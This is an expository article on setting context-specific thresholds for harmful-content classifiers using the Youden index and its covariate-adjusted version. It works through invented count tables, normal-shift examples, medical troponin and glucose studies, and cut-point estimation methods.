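# Context-dependent thresholds for harmful-content classifiers and the covariate-adjusted Youden index

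## Scores, thresholds and the Youden index

A harmful-content classifier is a program that gives each message a numerical score, which is higher when the message is more likely to be harmful. Companies use these classifiers to screen social-media posts, comments on news articles, and both users' messages to chatbots and the chatbots' replies. Someone has to choose a threshold, and the system flags any message that scores at or above it. A lower threshold catches more harmful messages but also flags more innocent ones.

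The best threshold may depend on the context, meaning the language, user population or deployment. Medical statisticians address the same problem in diagnostic tests with the covariate-adjusted Youden cut-point, which sets a separate threshold for each group of patients. No published study seems to have applied it to a harmful-content classifier, so any argument for or against using it there has to rely on derivation, results from medicine and results from related AI systems, which are not equally reliable.

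### From a message to a decision

Suppose a company runs a forum and sends each new post to OpenAI's moderation service. The service returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories of harm, along with yes-or-no flags. In the documentation's example, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence, which the service flags, and 0.38 for graphic violence, which it doesn't. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide advises operators to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic decision to block.

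This division of labour is standard. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) audited five commercial services, from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Google's sister unit Jigsaw, and describe much the same pipeline for all of them. The operator submits text, receives scores, and chooses both the threshold and what happens to posts that score above it. Besides deleting a post, a platform can put it behind an age barrier, attach a warning, stop recommending it, or send it to a human moderator if its score is near the threshold.

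Operators get little help choosing a threshold, and Hartmann and colleagues call on providers to give better guidance. A common starting point is 0.5. Mozilla.ai's guide to its wrapper around the OpenAI service, *openai moderation guardrail*, gives 0.5 as the default limit on the highest category score and suggests lowering it to block borderline content. The sample code in NVIDIA's *OpenAI Moderations API* page also uses 0.5, for violence. An older version of OpenAI's documentation, quoted in the forum thread *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, warned against interpreting the scores as probabilities, so a score above 0.5 may not mean that content is more likely harmful than not.

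A threshold also doesn't carry over from one service to another. Jigsaw's Perspective API, which handled 500 million requests a day in 2021, will close on December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Operators who tuned a threshold to its scores will have to find a new one for the scores of whatever classifier they use instead.

### One table of counts

An invented example is enough to define everything that follows. Human reviewers label 1,000 messages under a written policy and find 100 harmful and 900 benign. The classifier's scores fall into five bands. (A score exactly on a boundary belongs to the higher band.)

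| Score | Harmful messages | Benign messages | Share of the band that is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 40 | 9 | 82% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 30 | 36 | 45% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 15 | 90 | 14% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 10 | 225 | 4% |
| 0 to 0.2 | 5 | 540 | 1% |

Prevalence is the share of all messages that are harmful, here 10%. At a threshold of 0.6, the system flags 70 of the 100 harmful messages, so its sensitivity is 70%. It passes 855 of the 900 benign ones, so its specificity is 95%. Its false-positive rate, the share of benign messages that it flags, is 5%. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are harmful, which here is 70 out of 115, or 61%.

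Precision depends on how common harmful messages are, because it is calculated from both classes. Sensitivity uses only harmful messages and specificity only benign ones, so neither changes if harmful messages become rarer while each class keeps the same spread of scores. Silveira, Rocha and colleagues (2025), in *From blue November to broader diagnosis*, illustrate the effect on precision with an HIV test that has a sensitivity of 99.7% and a specificity of 98.5%. Among intravenous drug users in Brazil, with a prevalence of 23.1%, a positive result is correct about 95% of the time. In a general population with a prevalence of 0.24%, it is correct less than 14% of the time. Similarly, the invented classifier's precision at a threshold of 0.6 would fall from 61% to about 12% at a prevalence of 1%.

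The last column of the table shows how well the scores are calibrated. Scores are calibrated if, among messages given a score of *p*, a share *p* is harmful. These scores are badly calibrated in the middle of the range, where only 14% of messages scoring around 0.5 are harmful. An operator with enough labelled messages can correct this by replacing each score with the observed share of harmful messages, so that the middle band becomes 0.14. This keeps the messages in the same order, so the classifier gets no better at telling harmful messages from benign ones.

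### The ROC curve

Moving the threshold down through the bands, one at a time, gives a sensitivity and a false-positive rate at each stop.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Precision | Sensitivity + specificity − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 40% | 1% | 82% | 0.39 |
| 0.6 | 70% | 5% | 61% | 0.65 |
| 0.4 | 85% | 15% | 39% | 0.70 |
| 0.2 | 95% | 40% | 21% | 0.55 |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 10% | 0 |

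The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity on the vertical axis against the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis, with one point for each threshold. It starts at the bottom left, where the system flags nothing. A perfect classifier's curve would go straight up the left side and along the top. Random flagging catches the same share of harmful and benign messages, so its curve is the diagonal from bottom left to top right.

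The area under the curve (AUC) summarises the whole curve as the probability that a randomly chosen harmful message scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. For the invented classifier it is about 0.91. A high AUC doesn't guarantee good decisions, because a system operates at only one point on the curve. When Hartmann and colleagues ran Perspective on ToxiGen, a partly machine-generated dataset of implicit hate speech, the AUC was 83%, but at the threshold in use the service flagged only 1.2% of the benign texts and missed 75.4% of the hateful ones. They found that AUC was higher than accuracy in much of their data and suspected that threshold settings were partly responsible. That seems right at least for ToxiGen, where a lower threshold would have caught more hateful texts while raising the very low false-positive rate.

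### The Youden index

Which point on the curve, then? One answer is to take the threshold with the largest sum of sensitivity and specificity. Write Se(*c*) and Sp(*c*) for the sensitivity and specificity at threshold *c*. The Youden index is

J = max over *c* of [Se(*c*) + Sp(*c*) − 1],

and the threshold that reaches this maximum is the Youden cut-point. J is 0 when the scores of the two classes overlap completely and 1 when they separate completely. In the table the best value is 0.70, at a threshold of 0.4.

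J has a simple place on the ROC plot. Above any false-positive rate, the height of the curve is the sensitivity, and the height of the diagonal is the false-positive rate itself. The gap between them is Se(*c*) − (1 − Sp(*c*)), which is the expression in the brackets. So J is the greatest vertical distance between the curve and the diagonal. (Adding the two rates one for one also smuggles in a view about what each kind of mistake costs.)

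The measure is older than its name. In 1884 J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published the results of 2,803 tornado forecasts, of which 96.6% were correct. As Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, recounts, a critic soon pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have scored 98.2%. The philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed a better measure that November. Finley had forecast 28 of the 51 tornadoes and had raised a false alarm on 72 of the 2,752 other occasions, and Peirce subtracted the second rate from the first:

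28/51 − 72/2,752 = 0.523.

Peirce derived the index by imagining that an infallible forecaster made a fraction *i* of the forecasts and that somebody guessing at random made the rest. If the guesser says "tornado" at a rate *r*, the hit rate is *i* + (1 − *i*)*r* and the false-alarm rate is (1 − *i*)*r*. The difference between the two rates is *i*. By this interpretation, the invented classifier at threshold 0.4 does as well as a system that judges 70% of messages perfectly and tosses a coin for the other 30%.

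Meteorologists later gave the measure other names, including the Kuipers skill score and the true skill statistic. Ebert and Milne (2022), in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*, argue that it is the only skill score in the literature adequate for rare and severe events. Medical researchers know it from *Index for rating diagnostic tests* (Youden, 1950), in which Youden sought an objective way to rate imperfect tests and to decide whether two of them really differ.

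### Two other ways to find the same cut-point

Raising the threshold slightly lets through the messages that score between the old and new thresholds. Sensitivity falls by the share of all harmful messages in that band, and specificity rises by the share of all benign messages in it. The Youden index therefore rises as long as the band holds a larger share of the benign messages than of the harmful ones. In the example, the band from 0.2 to 0.4 holds 25% of the benign messages and 10% of the harmful ones, so raising the threshold from 0.2 to 0.4 increases the index. The band from 0.4 to 0.6 holds 10% of the benign messages and 15% of the harmful ones, so raising the threshold to 0.6 would lower the index, and the threshold stays at 0.4.

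With a continuous score, the slivers shrink to zero width and densities replace the shares. Ghosal (2025), in *Impact of Methodological Assumptions and Covariates on the Cutoff Estimation*, maximises F₀(*c*) − F₁(*c*), where F₀(*c*) is the share of benign cases scoring below *c* and F₁(*c*) is the share of harmful ones (healthy and diseased, in the original). At a smooth maximum the slope is zero, so the densities f₀(*c*) and f₁(*c*) are equal, and the Youden cut-point is where their curves cross.

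The other description follows from Bayes' rule. If π is the prevalence, the probability of harm at score *c* is

p(*c*) = π f₁(*c*) / [π f₁(*c*) + (1 − π) f₀(*c*)].

The densities are equal at the Youden cut-point, so they cancel, leaving p(*c*) = π. This means that the probability that a message with this score is harmful equals the prevalence, which is the first proposition in *A model-free estimation for the covariate-adjusted Youden index and its associated cut-point* (Xu, Wang and Fang, 2014). The rule therefore flags a message when it is more likely to be harmful than the average message is. The table is consistent with this, as closely as five bands allow. In the band just below the cut-point, 4% of messages are harmful, compared with 14% in the band just above, and the prevalence of 10% lies between the two.

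For both descriptions to hold exactly, the score has to be continuous and the probability of harm has to rise with it. If the score isn't continuous, the equalities hold only approximately, as they do here. If the highest scores went mostly to messages quoting slurs in order to report them, the densities would cross a second time near the top, and that crossing would mark a low point of the sum instead of a peak. This is plausible, since Hartmann and colleagues found that commercial services tend to wrongly flag counter-speech and reclaimed slurs. An operator can label messages from the top of the range to check whether such errors are common enough to reverse the trend there.

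Xu and colleagues point out that the meaning of "prevalence" depends on how researchers collected the sample. If they chose fixed numbers of harmful and benign cases, π is the harmful share of the sample, which may be very different from the share in the population. Moderation test sets are often built this way; Hartmann and colleagues balanced all of theirs between hateful and non-hateful text. If we rebalance the invented messages to equal numbers, the bands on either side of 0.4 become 29% and 60% harmful, with the new "prevalence" of 50% between them. The cut-point stays the same, but the probability attached to it changes, and so would the precision.

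Statisticians have proposed alternatives to maximising this sum. Ghosal compares it with choosing the point on the curve nearest the top-left corner, with maximising the product of sensitivity and specificity, and with a newer criterion that keeps both rates close to the AUC. All four methods give a threshold of 0.4 in the invented table, but in general their results can differ.

### Three rules for setting thresholds

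An operator who serves many contexts could maximize the Youden index separately in each, giving every language or product the threshold with the largest sum of sensitivity and specificity for that context. The operator could instead convert scores into probabilities calibrated within each context and flag everything above the same probability in all of them. A third approach is to fix a limit on errors in advance, such as a maximum false-positive rate, and set the threshold in each context to stay within it.

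These rules can give different thresholds even within one context. For the 1,000 invented messages, the Youden cut-point is 0.4, which flags 220 messages. A rule that flags messages with at least a 50% probability of harm sets the threshold at 0.8, because only 45% of the messages in the score band just below that are harmful. This flags 49 messages. Limiting the false-positive rate to 5% sets the threshold at 0.6, which flags 115.

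## The case for a separate Youden cut-point in each context

A blood-sugar reading that suggests diabetes in a forty-year-old may be unremarkable at seventy. Biostatisticians take cases like this as a reason not to use one threshold for everybody. Rodríguez-Álvarez and Inácio (2020), in *ROCnReg*, warn that pooling test results regardless of age or sex can lead to wrong or oversimplified decisions. In a 2003 textbook that Xu and colleagues quote, Margaret Pepe suggests comparing the pooled ROC curve with the curve for each group to see how much accuracy separate thresholds would add. One way to choose those thresholds is to find the Youden cut-point within each group.

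All of this work is about patients. Applying it to content moderation is an inference, although the mathematics is the same whatever the scores measure.

### The index within one context

Write *x* for the context. F₀(*c* | *x*) is the share of benign messages in context *x* that score below *c*, and F₁(*c* | *x*) is the corresponding share of harmful messages. The conditional ROC curve is the ROC curve of that context alone:

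ROC(*p* | *x*) = 1 − F₁(F₀⁻¹(1 − *p* | *x*) | *x*).

For a false-positive rate *p* of 5%, F₀⁻¹(0.95 | *x*) is the threshold that 5% of the context's benign messages score at or above, and the rest of the formula gives the sensitivity at that threshold.

The Youden index for the context is then

J(*x*) = max over *c* of [F₀(*c* | *x*) − F₁(*c* | *x*)].

The context-specific Youden cut-point, *c*\*(*x*), is the threshold at which this maximum occurs. *Nonparametric Bayesian Covariate-Adjusted Estimation of the Youden Index* (Inácio de Carvalho, de Carvalho and Branscum, 2017) defines both quantities this way. The context can be a category, such as a language, or a continuous quantity, such as the age of a user's account.

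### Why the average cannot fall

Suppose that an operator uses the same threshold *c* everywhere. In context *x*, sensitivity plus specificity minus one is then F₀(*c* | *x*) − F₁(*c* | *x*). J(*x*) is the largest value that this expression takes at any threshold, including *c*, so

F₀(*c* | *x*) − F₁(*c* | *x*) ≤ J(*x*) for every *x*.

Now give each context a weight *w*(*x*), such as its share of traffic, with the weights adding up to one. Multiplying both sides by the weights and summing over contexts gives

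Σ *w*(*x*)[F₀(*c* | *x*) − F₁(*c* | *x*)] ≤ Σ *w*(*x*) J(*x*).

Replacing a shared threshold *c* with a separate Youden cut-point in each context therefore can't lower the index in any context or its weighted average. The average stays the same only if *c* was already optimal in every context with nonzero weight.

The proof is almost trivial. It holds for score distributions of any shape and for any choice of weights, but it assumes that the operator knows the distributions. A cut-point estimated from a few dozen labelled messages could easily do worse than a shared threshold.

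### A shift of one unit

Consider two contexts in which the classifier is equally good. In context A, benign scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, written N(0,1), and harmful scores follow N(2,1). In context B, all scores are one unit higher, so benign scores follow N(1,1) and harmful scores N(3,1). (These scores are on an unbounded scale, like the log-odds that many classifiers compute before converting them to a number between 0 and 1.)

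Within each context, the two curves have the same width, so they cross halfway between their means. The Youden cut-point is therefore 1 in A and 2 in B. If both contexts count equally, the best shared threshold is 1.5.

| Context and threshold | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Sensitivity + specificity − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, own cut-point of 1 | 84.1% | 15.9% | 0.683 |
| B, own cut-point of 2 | 84.1% | 15.9% | 0.683 |
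| A, shared threshold of 1.5 | 69.1% | 6.7% | 0.625 |
| B, shared threshold of 1.5 | 93.3% | 30.9% | 0.625 |

Sharing a threshold lowers the index by 0.058 in each context and makes the error rates in the two contexts very different. The system flags benign messages in B more than four times as often as in A, and it misses 31% of the harmful messages in A but only 7% of those in B. Most of this difference doesn't show up in the index, because the context with more errors of one kind has fewer of the other.

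Even if scores in B were only half a unit higher than in A, a shared threshold would produce unequal false-positive rates. The best shared threshold would be 1.25, with a false-positive rate of about 11% in A and 23% in B, although the index would be 0.668, a loss of only 0.015. With a shift of two units, the index would drop to 0.477. For small shifts, the loss on the index grows roughly with the square of the shift, while the gap in false-positive rates grows roughly in proportion to it. Someone who cares about equal treatment therefore has a stronger reason to separate the thresholds than the index alone suggests.

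### How a pooled curve misleads

An operator who doesn't split the data by context sees only the pooled ROC curve, which in this example makes the classifier look worse than it is. Within either context, the AUC (the chance that a random harmful message outscores a random benign one) is 92%. If each context supplies half of the harmful and half of the benign messages, the pooled AUC is about 90%. It is lower because pooling also compares harmful messages from A with benign ones from B, where the means are only one unit apart and the harmful message scores higher 76% of the time. Comparing harmful messages from B with benign ones from A is easier, since the gap is three units, but this doesn't raise the average enough to compensate.

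Rodríguez-Álvarez and Inácio note that, in general, the pooled curve can differ from the conditional curve even when every context has the same conditional curve. They recommend a covariate-adjusted ROC curve, which averages the conditional curves, weighting each context by its share of the harmful cases. In the example, this average is the curve that A and B share.

The "covariate-adjusted Youden index" of Xu and colleagues is J(*x*), which lets the false-positive rate vary between contexts. It can be confused with a different rule, which chooses the point where that averaged curve is highest above the diagonal. That rule gives a single false-positive rate, which the operator applies in every context by setting different thresholds. The two rules agree for A and B because the best rate is 15.9% in both, but they can disagree when the classifier is better in one context than in the other.

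Pooling can also make a classifier look better than it is. Suppose 90% of harmful messages come from B and 90% of benign ones from A. The AUC rises to 97% in the pooled data, although it is still 92% within each context. Much of the pooled AUC now comes from distinguishing B's messages from A's.

This case also shows a limit of the proof. The shared threshold of 1.5 catches 91% of all harmful messages and flags 9% of all benign ones. Separate Youden cut-points catch 84% and flag 16%, which is worse on both counts. The inequality still holds because the index is higher within each context. But the pooled index equals the average over contexts only when each context supplies the same share of the harmful messages as of the benign ones, which requires prevalence to be the same in every context. Xu and colleagues assume this in their derivation.

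A defender of separate cut-points can object that the shared threshold keeps total errors lower in a way that harms benign users in B. The classifier's higher scores there are a crude signal of where harm is common, but they also lead the system to flag 31% of those users' innocent messages. That objection seems fair, but separate cut-points do produce more errors overall.

### Why prevalence is left out

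Biostatisticians who favour the index see its independence from prevalence as an advantage. In *Statistical Evaluation of Medical Tests*, Inácio, Rodríguez-Álvarez and Gayoso-Diz (2020) distinguish a test's accuracy (its sensitivity and specificity) from its practical usefulness, which also depends on how common the disease is.

A team can also estimate a Youden cut-point without knowing what share of messages is harmful. Researchers can estimate sensitivity and specificity from a case-control study, in which they recruit fixed numbers of sick and healthy people. A moderation team could likewise estimate a cut-point for Swahili by collecting 200 harmful and 200 benign Swahili messages. This is useful when harmful messages are so rare that a random sample would contain hardly any.

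Inácio de Carvalho and colleagues mention a weighted version of the index for cases where sensitivity and specificity shouldn't count equally. This version could take prevalence into account.

### Shifted scores and worse ranking

Context can affect a classifier in two ways that need different remedies. It can shift the scores of harmful and benign messages together, as between A and B, or make the classifier worse at ranking harmful messages above benign ones.

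Changing the threshold can fully correct for a shift in scores. As Inácio and colleagues note, the ROC curve stays the same under any strictly increasing transformation of the scores. If a classifier inflates the score of every message in one language but keeps the messages in the same order, that language's conditional ROC curve doesn't change, and the operator only has to find the new threshold for the point they want on it.

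Changing the threshold cannot fix poor ranking within a context. Suppose that in another context, C, benign scores follow N(0,1) and harmful scores follow N(1,1), so the classifier separates them poorly. The Youden cut-point is 0.5, where sensitivity and specificity are both 69.1% and J is 0.383. No other threshold gives a higher J, because changing the threshold only moves the system along C's lower ROC curve. The operator needs a better classifier for C or more human review.

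Medical data contain both effects. Inácio and colleagues studied HOMA-IR, a measure of insulin resistance, as a test for metabolic syndrome in 2,212 Spanish adults without diabetes. Among people aged 35 or under, the median log HOMA-IR was 1.06 with the syndrome and 0.53 without it; among people over 60, the medians were 0.82 and 0.60. The gap shrank by more than half, while the midpoint between the medians moved only from about 0.80 to 0.71. An age-specific threshold probably wouldn't help much, since the main problem is that the test is worse at distinguishing older people with the syndrome from those without it. Sex made little difference to the medians, and the area under the curve was about 0.69 for men and women.

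Blood sugar readings show both a shift and a loss of accuracy with age. Inácio de Carvalho and colleagues analysed readings from 286 adults in Cairo, 88 of them diabetic. Ignoring age, they estimated a Youden index of 0.66 and a cut-point of 127 mg/dL. When they let both depend on age, the cut-point rose with age and the index fell. Xu and colleagues found the same pattern in data on Pima Indians under 60. A higher cut-point for older people would recover the accuracy lost to the shift, but not the rest. The Cairo evidence for separate thresholds is also fairly modest, because the uncertainty band around the single cut-point lay partly inside the band for the age-specific ones.

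Medical data can't establish whether language or user population affects a harmful-content classifier in a similar way. An operator has to compare the conditional ROC curves. If they roughly coincide but the cut-points differ, separate thresholds should help a lot. Moderation also has complications that these medical examples lack. Users can switch languages or products to get a more lenient threshold, whereas patients can't change their age. Reviewers may also apply a labelling policy more strictly in one language than in another, so part of an apparent shift in scores may come from the labels.

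### Separate thresholds tested on patients

Cardiologists have tried separate thresholds for men and women in hospitals and tracked patients' outcomes. Damaged heart muscle releases a protein called troponin into the blood, and doctors measure it to diagnose heart attacks. The usual limit is the 99th percentile in a healthy reference population. This limit is about twice as high for men as for women, so a combined limit misses some women with heart damage. Separate limits hold the false-positive rate at 1% among healthy people of each sex. They are set by an error budget instead of the Youden index, but they are separated for the same reason, which is that scores shift between groups.

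Early results from separate troponin limits for women and men were encouraging. Shah, Griffiths and colleagues (2015), in *High sensitivity cardiac troponin and the under-diagnosis of myocardial infarction in women*, studied 1,126 patients with suspected acute coronary syndrome, meaning a heart attack or a closely related condition. According to the review *Clinical Biochemistry of Serum Troponin*, separate limits doubled the share of women diagnosed with a heart attack in that group from 11% to 22%, but raised the share of men only from 19% to 21%.

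*Sex-Specific Thresholds of High-Sensitivity Troponin in Patients With Suspected Acute Coronary Syndrome* (Lee, Ferry and colleagues, 2019) reports outcomes from High-STEACS, a much larger randomised trial of 48,282 patients at ten Scottish hospitals. Each hospital began with an older troponin test and a single limit of 40 or 50 nanograms per litre. It later switched to a more sensitive test, with limits of 16 for women and 34 for men, at an early or late date assigned at random. The hospitals ran both tests throughout but showed doctors only one result, so the researchers could tell which patients the new system reclassified.

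Across the whole trial, the new system identified heart-muscle injury in 4,991 women, 42% more than the 3,521 identified under the old one. For men the rise was 6%. Yet outcomes didn't clearly improve. Before the switch, 18% of women with injury had another heart attack or died of cardiovascular disease within a year, compared with 17% after it. The adjusted hazard ratio was 1.11, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.92 to 1.33. For men the rates were 18% and 15%, and the confidence interval again included no effect.

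The extra diagnoses don't seem to have been false alarms. About 13% of the reclassified women had one of these events within a year, compared with 2% of women below the limit. Lee and colleagues suggest that undertreatment is part of the explanation. Even after the switch, only 15% of women with injury had a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 34% of men. A moderation team could have the same problem if a new threshold flagged more harmful messages in a language for which the team had too few reviewers.

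High-STEACS provides imperfect evidence on separate thresholds, because the hospitals changed the troponin test and the limits at the same time. A Swedish study of 12,489 patients, also described in *Clinical Biochemistry of Serum Troponin*, likewise found more diagnoses but no major effect on outcomes. The CODE-MI trial, now under way, is a more direct comparison. Its investigators plan to include 24,000 patients, compare a lower limit for women with one overall limit, and follow outcomes for two years, according to the registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Hs-cTn*. They don't appear to have published results yet.

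Cardiology societies' new joint definition of a heart attack uses sex-specific troponin limits to define heart-muscle injury (Nedungadi, 2026, *Top Things to Know*). HCPLive (2026) reports that the societies made the change because uniform limits systematically under-recognise such injury in women. ACC's *Global CV Societies Release Updated Universal Definition of MI* (2026) also cites better diagnostic accuracy, particularly for women.

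## How a context-specific cut-point is estimated

The context-specific Youden cut-point depends on the score distributions of harmful and benign messages in each context. An operator has only a sample of labelled messages and must estimate the cut-point from it. Methods range from a simple search to a Bayesian model with dozens of parameters. A method that assumes more about the scores needs fewer labels, but its estimate can be far off if the assumptions are false.

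Biostatisticians tested these methods on patients and simulated data, but some of the known weaknesses would clearly matter for classifier scores too.

### Searching the observed scores

The simplest method is to split the labelled messages by context and, within each context, try every observed score as a threshold to find the one that maximizes the Youden index. Xu and colleagues note that the sample value of the index is constant between neighbouring scores, so checking only the observed scores is enough to find its maximum.

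Suppose a team has labelled ten Swahili messages, with scores again on an unbounded scale. The benign ones score −1.1, −0.3, 0.2, 0.9 and 1.6, and the harmful ones score 0.6, 1.3, 1.9, 2.4 and 3.0. A threshold of 0.6 catches all five harmful messages and flags two of the five benign ones, so the index is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. A threshold of 1.3 catches four harmful messages and flags one benign one, which gives 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A threshold of 1.9 catches three and flags none, which gives 0.6 − 0 = 0.6.

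Three very different thresholds therefore tie for best. One more labeled benign message would make the best threshold 1.3 if it scored 1.0, or 1.9 if it scored 1.7. Real samples are larger, but the estimate still changes abruptly as the team adds labels.

The search picks the threshold that did best on these particular messages, partly by luck, so the sensitivity and specificity measured on the same messages tend to be too high. Ghosal warns that this bias is worst in small samples. The easiest remedy is to measure both rates on labelled messages that weren't used to choose the threshold. If there are too few labels for that, a team can at least report the uncertainty. *Semiparametric Joint Inference for Sensitivity and Specificity at the Youden-Optimal Cut-Off* (2026) derives confidence regions for the two rates together.

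### Why the cut-point is harder to estimate than the index

The index is nearly flat around its maximum. In context A from the earlier example, where benign scores follow N(0,1) and harmful scores N(2,1), moving the threshold from 1 to 1.25 lowers the index only from 0.683 to 0.668. Detecting such a small difference requires a large sample. An operator can therefore estimate the maximum index quite accurately and still be uncertain which threshold achieves it.

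The error in the threshold found by the search shrinks roughly as *n*^(−1/3), where *n* is the number of labelled messages in each class. If the threshold is off by a small distance *d*, the true index falls by an amount proportional to *d*². In the sample, the difference in the index between the right threshold and the wrong one depends only on the messages that score between them. There are roughly *nd* of these, and random variation in their number changes the sample index by about √(*nd*)/*n*, or √(*d*/*n*). The search can't reliably reject the wrong threshold until *d*² is larger than √(*d*/*n*), which happens when *d* is around *n*^(−1/3).

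Merkl and Mohammadi (2007), in *Optimal Third Root Asymptotic Bounds in the Statistical Estimation of Thresholds*, studied how to estimate the point where two densities cross. They proved lower bounds on the estimation error, which shrinks with the cube root of the sample size, and constructed estimators that reach those bounds. The error in the index J shrinks faster, with the square root of the sample size. In simulations from *Semiparametric Inference of the Youden Index and the Optimal Cutoff Point* (2020), the typical error in J fell from about 0.078 with 50 cases per class to 0.037 with 200. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as many labels for J and eight times as many for a cut-point found by search.

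For context A, large-sample theory gives these standard errors (the typical size of the sampling error):

| Labelled messages per class | Cut-point, by search | Cut-point, as midpoint of the two means | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 400 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 800 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The middle column assumes that the operator knows both score distributions are normal with equal variance. With that knowledge, 50 messages per class give a better estimate than 800 without it. This is consistent with the bound, which applies to estimators that must work for a broad range of densities.

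Kernel smoothing is a compromise between searching the observed scores directly and assuming a fixed shape for their distributions. It replaces each observed score with a small bump and finds where the two smoothed densities cross. Hsieh and Turnbull (1996), in *Nonparametric Methods for Evaluating Diagnostic Tests*, compared the convergence rates of empirical and smoothed estimators. Fluss, Faraggi and Reiser (2005), in *Estimation of the Youden Index and its associated cutoff point*, compared both approaches with normal models and transformations to normality in a large simulation. According to Xu and colleagues, the simulation results favour kernel smoothing when researchers don't want to restrict the shape of the distributions.

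### Regression with normal errors

Splitting the data by context wastes information if the contexts are related. For example, if the context is account age, messages from two-year-old accounts are informative about three-year-old ones. Faraggi proposed a regression method in 2003 that uses this information, and Rodríguez-Álvarez and Inácio describe it step by step. The analyst fits one straight line to the benign scores and another to the harmful scores, with the context as the explanatory variable. The scatter around each line gives that class's standard deviation. The method then assumes each class's scores in context *x* are normally distributed, with means μ₀(*x*) and μ₁(*x*) from the lines and standard deviations σ₀ and σ₁.

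The cut-point follows from setting the two densities equal. If σ₀ = σ₁, the densities are equal where the score is equally far from both means, so

*c*\*(*x*) = [μ₀(*x*) + μ₁(*x*)] / 2.

If the benign mean falls by 0.3 for each year of account age and the harmful mean falls by 0.1, the cut-point falls by 0.2 a year.

If the standard deviations differ, taking logarithms of the two densities gives

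(*c* − μ₀)² / 2σ₀² + ln σ₀ = (*c* − μ₁)² / 2σ₁² + ln σ₁,

which is a quadratic equation in *c*. When the harmful mean is the higher one, the cut-point is the solution

*c*\* = [σ₁²μ₀ − σ₀²μ₁ + σ₀σ₁√D] / (σ₁² − σ₀²),

where D = (μ₁ − μ₀)² + 2(σ₁² − σ₀²) ln(σ₁/σ₀), and all the means depend on *x*. With means of 0 and 2 and standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, the cut-point is 1.09 instead of the midpoint of 1. The quadratic also has a solution at −4.29, where the wider harmful curve rises above the benign one again. Hardly any messages score that low, so an operator can ignore it.

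This method needs few labels, but it relies heavily on the assumption of a normal distribution. In *Estimating the optimal threshold for a diagnostic biomarker*, Subtil and Rabilloud (2014) used data from 289 men treated for prostate cancer to estimate a threshold for each man's lowest PSA reading after treatment, above which doctors should look for a recurrence. They used a version of the index that weights the two kinds of error. A normal model of the log readings gave a threshold of 0.098. A Student-*t* distribution, which has a similar shape but allows for outliers, gave 0.153, and a direct search gave 0.170.

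More data doesn't fix this problem. In another of their simulations, the diseased group was a mixture of two normal distributions, as might happen when patients are at different stages of a disease. They fitted a single normal distribution to it and computed intervals that should have contained the true threshold 95% of the time. In two of the three settings, the intervals contained it less than 2% of the time with 50 cases per class and essentially never with 100 or more, because larger samples narrowed the intervals around the wrong value. Harmful messages are probably a mixture too, since they include both blatant slurs and veiled insults that a classifier scores much lower.

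Pepe's 1998 version of the regression method keeps the linear models but drops the assumption that the errors are normally distributed. It standardises the residuals in each class and uses their observed distribution instead. This allows for skew and outliers, but it still assumes that the standardised errors have the same distribution in every context.

### Letting the mean and spread follow curves

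Kernel regression also drops the assumption that the mean score changes linearly with account age. To estimate the mean benign score for three-year-old accounts, it averages the scores of benign messages from accounts of about that age, giving the most weight to the closest. It then averages the squared differences from this mean in the same way, which gives a variance that can change with age. Finally, it divides each score's difference from the mean by the standard deviation at that age, pools the results within each class, and searches a grid of thresholds for the highest Youden index at each age.

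The analyst has to decide how wide a range of account ages counts as "about that age". A narrow window gives a noisy curve and a wide one smooths away real changes, so software usually picks the width by cross-validation, which tests how well each width predicts scores left out of the fit. The method still assumes that only the mean and the spread depend on the context. If the scores of harmful content had one peak for new accounts and two for old ones, the method would miss that change.

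### Aiming directly at the cut-point

Every method so far that uses more than one context at a time models the scores first and then derives a threshold from the model. Xu and colleagues instead estimate the curve *c*(*x*) directly, by treating the choice of threshold as a classification problem with unequal penalties.

If a share π of the sample is harmful, each missed harmful message costs 1/π and each flagged benign message costs 1/(1 − π). With 100 harmful and 900 benign messages, a miss costs 10 and a false alarm about 1.1. The average cost is then

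π(1 − Se)/π + (1 − π)(1 − Sp)/(1 − π) = 2 − (Se + Sp),

so the threshold with the lowest cost is also the one with the largest sum of sensitivity and specificity. Statisticians call this a weighted 0-1 loss, because before weighting each message counts as 1 if the system gets it wrong and 0 if it gets it right.

A computer can search for one threshold under this loss, but not for a whole curve. The loss jumps when the curve crosses a message's score and is flat everywhere else, so it can't be used to work out which way to move the curve. Xu and colleagues replace the jump with a short slope. Let *u* be the distance from the score to the threshold, positive if the message is on the correct side. Their surrogate loss is 1 when *u* is zero or negative, falls linearly to 0 as *u* rises to a small number δ, and stays there. They prove that the solution approaches the true cut-point as δ shrinks,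 and they use δ = 0.1 in practice. The algorithm that minimises the loss may still stop at a solution that isn't the best one.

The curve has the form

*c*(*x*) = *b* + Σ *a*ᵢ K(*x*ᵢ, *x*),

where K is a kernel, a function that is large when the contexts *x*ᵢ and *x* are close together. The sum runs over the labelled cases, so each of them can push the threshold up or down for contexts like its own. A penalty keeps the coefficients *a*ᵢ small. If the penalty is very strong, they all shrink towards zero and the curve flattens into a single threshold *b* for everyone.

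Xu and colleagues compared their method with the normal and kernel regressions on simulated data, running each setting 50 times. This table gives the mean squared error of the estimated cut-points, first with 100 cases in total and then with 500.

| Simulated scores | Direct method | Normal regression | Kernel regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, one covariate | 0.13, then 0.05 | 0.09, then 0.07 | 0.07, then 0.04 |
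| Skewed, one covariate | 0.96, then 0.28 | 1.07, then 0.95 | 0.90, then 0.31 |
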